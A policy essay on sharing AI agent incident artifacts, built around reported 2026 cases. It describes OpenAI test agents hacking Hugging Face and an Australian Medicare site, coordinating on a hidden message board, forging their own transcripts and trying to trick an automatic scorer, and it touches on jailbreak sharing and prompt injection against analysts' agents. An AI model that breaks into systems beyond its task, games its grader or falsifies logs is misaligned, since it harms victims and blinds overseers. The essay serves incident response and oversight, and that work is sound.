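Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 hashes from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research to find out how much of the collected material had reached real victims. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on the company's customers' protected computers. Many of the others were demonstrations by researchers, and some were ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. Security teams had also uploaded the same file repeatedly to test their defences, so a count of uploads would exaggerate the spread.

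The 3% may be too low. Unit 42's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before it published the report, so they could not include samples that first appeared later. Unit 42 does not say how many such samples there were. The records also cover only one company's customers.

Its data are more convincing in showing that the number of hashes for a threat need not match the number of sightings. FunkSec, a ransomware family probably written with AI help, accounts for eight of the 12 hashes in Unit 42's list, although the text mentions seven variants. The samples came from one code base, and the seven in the text date from a single week in January 2025. Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program, has one hash but turned up in more than 50 organisations and produced more records than anything else in the study. Ranking threats by number of hashes would have put FunkSec far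 ahead.

### The log at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could identify them, and they left almost every kind of artifact. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running on its own computers. OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged their involvement on 21 July.

Five days earlier, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It thought the scaffold resembled one for security research, but it did not know which model the agents used or whether that model was hosted or downloadable. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its own computers, but the weights and the model's reasoning were on OpenAI's computers.

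The log was also difficult to analyse. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the passwords in the log within the company. Other users of agent logs would have the same problem, and those without suitable hardware might be unable to study them.

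Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. The passage refers to "the agent", although outside investigators with access to OpenAI's records later counted about 700 agents in the attack. The singular may just be loose wording, but it is hard to tell from a list of actions how many agents performed them.

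### How the two companies matched their evidence

The evidence connecting the two companies consisted of credentials, an outside account and a server name. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

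Neither a weights hash nor a fingerprint would have helped Hugging Face, because the agents' main model was an internal research prototype and no outsider had a copy or a reference fingerprint to compare against. The short-lived artifacts at the bottom of the table resolved the matter in a day.

A shared repository might not have made this much faster. If Hugging Face had deposited hashes of the stolen credentials on 16 July, OpenAI could have matched them only after it found the credentials in its own files, which it did on 20 July. The server name might have been more useful because it belonged to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had found the name by 16 July, depositing it could have led someone to OpenAI up to four days earlier. The published accounts do not give the date Hugging Face found the name.

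OpenAI had relevant evidence before the attack. On 27 June its staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board, but let the run continue. On 5 July they took the store offline and preserved its contents. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not understand at the time what the board was or why it mattered. A company in that position would have had no reason to send a specimen anywhere.

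### What outsiders saw of OpenAI's records

The most detailed outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work at METR and the other at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

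| Evidence | Who held it | When outsiders saw or heard of it | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attack | Hugging Face | 16 July | totals and a timeline |
| Weights of the main model | OpenAI | not shown to the investigators | nothing |
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | investigators, from 29 July | at most 30 raw extracts of reasoning, plus paraphrases |
| Message board | OpenAI | public talk, 5 August | extracts and statistics |
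| Test instructions | OpenAI | investigators, by August | a short description |
| Outside storage account | OpenAI and Hugging Face | by 5 August | its existence, with the service called "Organization 1" |

OpenAI first disclosed the message board at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

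The additional records changed the explanation of the attack, because the actions in Hugging Face's log fit both a plan to steal the test's solutions and a plan to trick its automatic scorer. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning, and found that the agents were mostly interested in how the scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and they hoped to trick the scorer into passing them.

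The records also show that identifying a model reveals little about how many agents were involved. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on two models, the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents used the board. Two hashes, one for each model, would have covered nearly all of them, along with the thousands of other agents in the same tests that never found the board.

Agents' names were confusing too. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent that had been assigning work to the others. Someone who received a few hundred messages from a repository, without the transcripts, could easily make the same mistake and never discover it.

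### Falsified and incomplete logs

Some of the agents had tampered with their own transcripts. They expected the scorer to read the transcripts, and developed a way to make them record one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones because a successful forgery might leave no trace.

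Many transcripts also lacked part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

Contributors of agent logs should record which system made each log, when it was copied and whether the agent could have edited it before then. GISAID has never needed this kind of metadata, because a virus cannot edit its sequence in a laboratory's files. Having logs from both the agent and the victim of an intrusion would help, because users could compare the commands the agent recorded with those the victim's system received.

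Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not be sure it had never misled them on purpose. The reading used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free but few users of a repository could afford.

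### What OpenAI did not release

By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models, though on 29 July it found another version still in use. It later moved the files to restricted storage. The outside investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test how it would behave with a different prompt or an easier task. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

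Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30, citing intellectual property, and also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. They had agreed that OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues marked gaps in the published version and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Outsiders have to trust them on this, though OpenAI did twice invite them back to look at more data.

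OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's report covers both episodes, but the investigators did not check them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to be as independent as the US agency that examines air crashes.

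Some of the secrecy is justified. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier agents' work. A person or agent with a repository account could do the same with an unedited log. This is a strong argument for removing passwords and attack code from public copies, but a much weaker one for withholding the agents' reasoning about why they joined in.

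## Who should contribute AI agent artifacts, and who should see them?

OpenAI could decide what the Hugging Face investigators published because it held nearly all the evidence. Developers will often hold the most revealing artifacts, and they have a lot to lose by sharing them. OpenAI faced some of this risk in Australia, where one of its agents broke into a government website in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal

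In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics website that another agency, Services Australia, ran for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, dates the break-in to the early hours of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but the other accounts agree on June.

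OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency close the hole while OpenAI checked. The agency was slow too, taking the website offline only on 15 September. The email had gone to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

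OpenAI had the agent's records, and Services Australia had the server and its logs. The agency did not know there was anything to search for until OpenAI told it. According to KBIA, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

Australia's prime minister then announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. His anger was understandable, but the inquiry might lead a lawyer at another AI company to conclude that it is safer not to search old records for break-ins nobody else has noticed. Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

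With a repository, Services Australia could have heard about the break-in 29 days sooner, if OpenAI had deposited the agent's log on 12 August and the custodian automatically alerted organisations that appear in new deposits. A repository would not have shortened the eight weeks before 12 August, because neither organisation had noticed the break-in.

### What each holder would gain and risk

A developer would benefit from learning where else its agents, or stolen copies of its weights, had turned up. But contributing artifacts would expose it to prosecution and to lawsuits from victims. Its logs could also reveal how it trains and instructs its models, or what its customers typed.

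Cloud companies and model hosts would like to find customers who use stolen cards or keys. But they would be depositing records about customers, some of them innocent, and privacy law or their own contracts may forbid this. A host that made many deposits could also gain a reputation for harboring rogue agents, even if it had only searched more thoroughly than other hosts.

Victims want to know who attacked them and whether the attacker is still in their systems. They fear publicity, and their logs contain a lot of their customers' data. Many will not realise that an AI agent was involved.

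Security firms see attacks on thousands of customers and sell what they learn, so they will deposit artifacts if they expect to get more from the repository than they give. Independent researchers would be the most willing to contribute, because they would gain most from public credit and have the fewest trade secrets to protect. However, they seldom have much to deposit. For example, the volunteers who studied the agents on Tencent's cloud had the agents' replies but not their instructions. Depositing material found by probing someone else's computers could also get researchers into legal trouble.

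### What companies share now

Six companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards;
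- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and skill at hacking.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, so a private group is already pooling one kind of artifact. It is less clear whether the members' agreement covers logs from an agent that has escaped control. An agent that breaks into a health website is not attacking a model, so it may not count as a threat under the agreement, although members could perhaps share its log as evidence of autonomy.

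Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models, and warning an outside victim is not one of them. The full agreement may allow such warnings, but a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it does or find out how the Forum enforces its rules.

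Companies also share privately with partners they choose, so outsiders may think they are sharing nothing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack other organisations. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise (file hashes, addresses and similar traces that let defenders check whether the same attacker has targeted them). Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but regretted that it left out the prompts and code samples. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology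 firms, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly.

Klein's answer is reasonable on security grounds, since the attackers would have read a public list too. But a hospital with no agreement got nothing, and sceptics had no way to test Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Beaumont suspected the company had left the indicators out to avoid being caught exaggerating. So withholding artifacts can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later report from the same team, includes a section for indicators.

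Public databases store reports of incidents, as the AI Incident Database does for the espionage case. It lists the case as incident 1263 and collects news coverage of it, such as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). This coverage helps readers follow the argument about the attack, but someone who found a strange program on a server could not use the database to check whether it was the one used in the attack.

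Laws mostly require developers to report incidents to governments, which keep the reports confidential. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and exempts those reports from public-records requests. Developers must give a short, plain description of the incident but don't have to submit any artifacts. The European Union's AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but other defenders learn nothing from the reports unless the authority shares information from them.

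OpenAI announced disclosure rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, the track that handles incidents affecting outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track. OpenAI published six reports the day it announced the rules but left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least a month. The deadlines therefore cover incidents that risk only embarrassment to OpenAI, but not those after which outsiders may need to repair a server.

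The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late. It quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no explicit standard for disclosure.

### Open access

Nobody can predict who will first come across a rogue agent. It might be a technician at a school in Nairobi, who would search for a file's hash but would not apply for an account and wait. An open archive would let the technician search immediately, and no custodian could later revoke that access. Sceptics could also use the archive to check what companies claim about their own agents.

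But attackers could also read everything, and the custodian could not take back what it had released. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that high-risk biological data cannot be recalled once it is on the open web, and the same is true of a leaked model or working attack code. Open access therefore suits hashes of widely copied files, but almost no artifacts that can be run.

### Registered access with credit

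Registering users would let a custodian share more than an open archive could, because the custodian would know who had seen each artifact and could close the account of anyone who leaked one. Researchers and security firms would get public credit for the artifacts they contributed, as laboratories do for sequences in GISAID.

The custodian would still have trouble telling defenders from attackers. Anthropic's September report describes hackers linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting security flaws to two companies they were also extorting. They appeared to read other people's reports of flaws to prepare attacks. Such an applicant would have a real name on file somewhere and a record of helping companies. Registration makes misuse easier to trace, but it is not enough protection for the most dangerous artifacts.

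Virologists want their names beside sequences as credit for good work, but readers will take a developer's name beside an escaped agent as an admission that the developer lost control of it. Such a company would rather have a private, dated receipt to show a regulator or court that it came forward promptly. The receipt also proves when the company knew, which is a drawback for companies that report slowly.

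Giving depositors an immediate answer would probably attract more deposits than any form of credit, as it does at VirusTotal. But a new repository would find few matches. If it held 5% of the scaffolds that rogue agents were using, 19 out of 20 victims who deposited a scaffold would learn only that it matched nothing. The custodian could offer analysis instead. A victim without Hugging Face's hardware and staff might be willing to deposit a log in return for having someone competent read it.

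A contributor whose name is kept confidential may still be easy to identify from the artifact. Hugging Face identified OpenAI from the name of its server, and a prompt can contain a company's internal project names. A custodian can promise to hide the contributor's name from users but shouldn't guarantee anonymity.

### A reciprocal club

Companies will show a few trusted peers material they would not post publicly. The Forum's members have done so, and VirusTotal's 2016 rule brought in several reluctant security companies. A club can also act on a breach of trust more easily than a public archive can, because its members know each other and want to stay.

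However, applying a quota like the Cyber Threat Alliance's to agent artifacts would reward developers with poor security, because they would have more artifacts to offer than developers whose agents never escape. The club could instead accept contributions such as analysts' time, detection tools or computing power, but these are harder to count.

The rule would also exclude Services Australia, which had one incident to contribute, along with most hospitals, universities and journalists. The Forum's six companies do not include Hugging Face or any of the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Zhipu, one of those developers, makes GLM-5.2, which replicated itself in Zhou and Freeman's tests. A group of American developers would mostly pool evidence about hosted models, which their owners can switch off, and might be the last to hear about copies that nobody can switch off.

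Another problem with letting only developers in is that they would learn about each other's accidents while the people harmed would not. Several members have had agents break into other organisations' systems.

### Compulsory deposit with a public authority

A legal duty to disclose would address developers' incentives directly. It would bind every developer, careful or careless, so disclosure would no longer put the honest ones at a disadvantage. In the Medicare case, OpenAI chose how long to delay. A law could have required it to send the agent's log to an authority within, say, three days of finding the breach.

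Requiring companies to deposit artifacts might also discourage them from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own past runs. A company has a reason to search less if it must hand over whatever it finds to a government that can prosecute it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report. Its members would benefit from weak reporting laws, but the reasoning is sound. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep logs and search them, and by barring prosecutors from using promptly deposited artifacts as evidence against the company that deposited them, though victims would still want the right to sue.

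Even a well-written law requiring deposit would miss many artifacts. The operator of a deliberately released agent will not comply, and the developer of a downloadable model has no records of what other people's copies do. Hosts and victims have those records, but requiring every hacked small business to deposit logs would produce many poor-quality ones. Mandatory deposit therefore suits developers and large hosts best, with voluntary deposit for everyone else.

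### Prompts, code and personal data

Klein told CyberScoop that building the scaffold was the hardest and most labour-intensive part of the 2025 espionage campaign. Publishing it would have spared imitators that work. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's report, publicly available programs such as PentAGI gave anyone who downloaded them much of the same scaffolding. The argument for hiding an ordinary hacking scaffold has therefore weakened within a year, but it remains strong for a scaffold that can reliably copy itself or that exploits an unfixed flaw.

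Logs contain a lot of other people's information because an agent records whatever it reads. In the same report, Anthropic says the Chinese company Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude, which contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. None of these people could have agreed to appear in a repository. Contributors can publish summaries instead, as Anthropic did with its findings from 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year. This protects the people in the logs, but outsiders have to trust the summary.

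### False deposits

Suppose a start-up wants to embarrass a rival. It writes a prompt instructing an agent to steal passwords, adds a request to the rival's model, and deposits both as files recovered from a hacked server. The files work and name a real model, and the custodian has no way to distinguish a fabricated prompt from a recovered one. VirusTotal also received poisoned uploads, but in that case an analyst could at least compare the doctored program with the original.

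Honest contributors can also blame the wrong company. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded many of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If one of those customers had deposited an agent's log, the metadata would have named Kimi as the source of text that Claude generated. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so a careful custodian would want to check this accusation against records from more than one company.

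If a contributor blames a company in a deposit, the custodian could mark the deposit as unconfirmed until independent evidence supports the claim, such as the victim's server logs or the model provider's account records. The custodian should notify the company and let it add evidence, but not let it remove the deposit, because companies could then hide evidence against themselves.

### AI agents as users and contributors

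Some of the repository's readers would be agents working for attackers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. If anyone could use the repository to check whether a file resembled a known scaffold, those agents could submit altered versions until one matched nothing. Limiting the number of searches would slow them down, and showing similarity results only to registered users would make them easier to spot.

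Defenders' agents face a different danger, from specimens like FRUITSHELL that contain text meant to mislead them. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* offers rewards for finding text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do harm, provided the text works at least half the time. A prompt in the repository could hijack an analyst's agent in this way, by accident or by design. Anyone who uses an agent to read specimens should run it without passwords, internet access or the power to change the collection.

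Agents might also deposit files themselves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents were struggling to share files for a joint task in April 2026, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. A repository that accepted anonymous deposits and displayed them immediately would be convenient for this kind of sharing. An escaped agent could also store code there for its copies, at the custodian's expense. Holding new deposits until someone has checked them would prevent this, but would make them available more slowly.

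### Biosecurity Data Levels

Scientists have proposed a way to grade access to dangerous biological data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in Science, argue that governments should restrict a narrow band of new pathogen data that could help an AI model design a worse virus, and leave the rest open. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

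| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing of special concern; nearly all biological data | open |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or evade tests | users with accredited identities, hardware keys |
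| 3 | what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and drugs | approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
| 4 | how to make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | advance screening of users, inside a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers run their programs where the data is stored instead of downloading it, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already study patient records this way.

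Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left many viral sequences out of the training data, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting unfamiliar ones. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, so the more detailed data in the upper levels may matter less than they assume.

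Under the proposal, an independent board would also write the rules, and researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal to a neutral body. Restrictions would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. According to the Science article, as Newsmax quotes it, the rules should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries.

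Much of this would carry over to agent artifacts. Grading each artifact by its danger is better than setting one access rule for the whole collection, and secure environments suit logs well. Dates and appeals would help anyone a custodian refuses.

The grading would need changes because it covers data that is dangerous in bulk. Limiting downloads of such data helps because a model learns from thousands of records, but even a single copy of an agent's scaffold is dangerous. The nearest parallel is a proposal for biological AI tools, which people can run, as they can scaffolds. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the biosecurity group NTI|bio, proposes basing access to each tool on its risk.

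An artifact's danger also changes faster than that of a virus. A stolen password is harmless once its owner cancels it, and attack code loses most of its value when companies fix the flaw it exploits. A scaffold that works poorly can become more dangerous as soon as someone releases a better model to run in it. Each restricted artifact therefore needs a review date.

The emergency exception for outbreaks applies least well to AI agents. Governments can release a virus's genome partly because the virus cannot read it, whereas agents in a fast-growing rogue population, and their operators, could read whatever a custodian released. Defenders would urgently need hashes, internet addresses and repair instructions, but publishing a working scaffold could help someone start a second population.

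### An access table

The table below lists the widest access that the hazards of each type of artifact seem to allow. "Vetted investigators" are people the custodian has approved for a particular inquiry and who work in a secure environment. "The party concerned" is whoever can act on the artifact, such as the developer of a stolen model or the company that issued a password.

| Artifact | Anyone | Registered users | Vetted investigators | The party concerned |
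|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of weights | yes; nobody can run a hash | yes, with alerts; they can report new sightings | yes, with the contributor's name; they may need to ask questions | yes; the developer can identify the version |
| Weights | only a link, if already public; another copy adds no danger | same; nobody can recall a leaked model | may query but not download; tests need only the answers | the developer gets a copy; it must confirm the theft |
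| Prompt | a description; it warns people without helping imitators | text without names or attack steps; defenders can search for the wording | full text; the cuts may hide the agent's purpose | passages about itself; it may be the next target |
| Scaffold | its hash, after a delay; an early one may alert the attacker | similarity searches, with limits; they can find relatives without getting the code | full code; they must see how it works | code found on its own machines; it has to remove it |
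| Logs | totals and a timeline; these expose nobody | an edited log; it teaches the method of attack | full log; edits could hide forgery | entries about its own systems; it has to repair them |
| Accounts, keys and addresses | none; the owner may be another victim | may check for a key they already hold; random keys are safe to compare by hash | full details; these link separate incidents | the exact value at once; only the issuer can cancel it |

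Delaying the publication of scaffold hashes keeps a deposit from tipping off the attacker, which an upload to VirusTotal can do. Seven days might be enough for the victim to remove the agent. If a scaffold has already turned up in 30 places, publishing its hash would reveal little, so the custodian could publish it at once.

Model weights are the hardest case. Testing a recovered model on the custodian's computers would answer questions that the Hugging Face investigators could not. But the repository would then hold working copies of stolen models, which would attract thieves. A custodian without very good security should keep only the hash and leave the file with the model's developer. If nobody can identify the developer, a government laboratory could hold the file.

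Some of these entries have stronger support than others. The secure environment, search limits and approval of individual uses come from published proposals for pathogen data, and nobody has tried them on agent artifacts. The registered tier is an inference from GISAID, while delayed hashes and searches without downloads are inferences from what went wrong at VirusTotal. The last column is based on two cases, the Medicare breach and the credentials that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face. In both, the fastest useful step was to tell one organisation something that nobody else needed to know.

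That column is also the easiest to start with. A custodian could accept artifacts, work out whom they concern and tell those people the same day, before deciding who else could see the artifacts. It would need a list of security contacts at governments, hosts and developers, and each contact would have to check email more than once a day.

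## Who should run such a repository, and what should bind them?

Even a repository that only forwarded warnings would need someone to run it every day for years. Its custodian would also hold evidence against AI developers and governments, its most likely funders. So the choice of custodian depends partly on what would happen if a funder lost interest or wanted to stop an inquiry.

### How shared services get interrupted

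The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program numbers publicly known software flaws so that people in different companies can tell they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under a US government contract. In April 2025, MITRE gave about a day's warning that the contract would expire on the 16th. According to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), the existing list would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added nothing new.

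The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. CISA later said there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem, and that the service never stopped. CISA may be right about the cause, but the program still had no second funder ready to take over if CISA failed to sign an extension.

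In January 2026 the CVE program's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board cannot see what the new contract says. A law might make the program more secure. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. By August officials were warning against rules that would stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). Their worry is reasonable, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026), and a detailed law written for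 the old volume would soon have been out of date.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped updating many of its databases in 2025 without explaining why. The Scientist describes a study of 82 databases that the CDC had previously updated at least once a month. By October, updates to 38 of them had paused, including all 33 that dealt with vaccination.

The government shutdown that October cannot explain most of the pauses, because 34 of the 38 had received nothing new since April or earlier. The researchers thought budget and staff cuts might have contributed, and noted that the pauses coincided with the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine sceptic, as health secretary. The timing does not prove that he ordered the pauses, but general cuts would be unlikely to affect one subject so selectively.

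On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Hugging Face had turned down an investment from Nvidia about eight months earlier. Its executives said in January that its strength in open models came from its neutrality, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will Remain an Open Platform*.

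Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. He resigned in November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concerns that a new leader might not share his enthusiasm for open models. The board brought him back on 23 November, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026). Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks Huang's promises, reports that three of the four appear in Nvidia's securities filing, but the promise about hardware does not. Hugging Face's users probably couldn't enforce even those three in court.

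Nvidia does not expect to complete its purchase of Hugging Face until the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has been asking if the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which people obtain AI models. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that bloggers have urged people to download the models they care about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied, "We're not going anywhere!"

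A shutdown seems unlikely, since people who run open models also buy Nvidia's chips. But a host can remove individual files without closing. Qazinform notes that a modified version of the model GLM-5.3 was removed from Hugging Face in October for breaking the site's content policy, and that there was no evidence Nvidia was involved. An investigator who found a file with the same hash on a hacked server could then no longer download the original from Hugging Face for comparison. A custodian that publishes only links to public models should therefore keep private copies of them.

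### Six candidates

| Custodian | Who pays | Who can sell or close it | Can it investigate its funders? | Would foreign contributors trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | taxpayers | ministers or the legislature | companies, yes; its own government, hardly | those in allied countries might |
| Industry body | member companies | the members | only as far as they allow | rivals and victims would be wary |
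| Company | customers and investors | its owners | not reliably | until a rival buys it |
| Independent nonprofit | donors, grants, fees | its board or members | yes, if none of them dominates | if its board and money are international |
| Intergovernmental body | member states | member states | companies, yes; states, rarely | widely, except in states that stay out |
| Federation of mirrored stores | a different funder for each store | nobody alone | one store can investigate another's funder | they can choose a store they trust |

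A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute is the best candidate to hold the most dangerous artifacts, because a government can guard stolen model weights better than a charity can. But governments use AI agents too, and if the institute traced an intrusion to its own country's intelligence service, a minister could end the inquiry. Foreign victims would know this and might decide not to deposit anything.

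The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a government-led AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, under the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among American operators of critical infrastructure. That audience would not include Services Australia, which needed to hear about an American company's agent. The department is also CISA's parent, so the centre could run into the same contract trouble as the CVE program.

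An industry body could start soonest, because the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange material. But they would also set the budget of the body that investigated their accidents. Even if no member could pay more than a fifth of the costs, the Forum's six members could fund the whole body by paying a sixth each, and they share an interest in a custodian that investigates little. A limit on funding therefore has to cover developers as a group as well as each company.

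VirusTotal has shown that a company can run a repository for two decades and get customers to pay for it. However, a sale can change the custodian's interests. If Hugging Face ran the repository and its sale to Nvidia went through, its owner would be an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers whose agents have broken into other organisations. Delangue says he wants to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, according to DW, but its neutrality would then depend on Nvidia.

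Contributors may also leave before a new owner breaks any promise. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought its maker. OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract.

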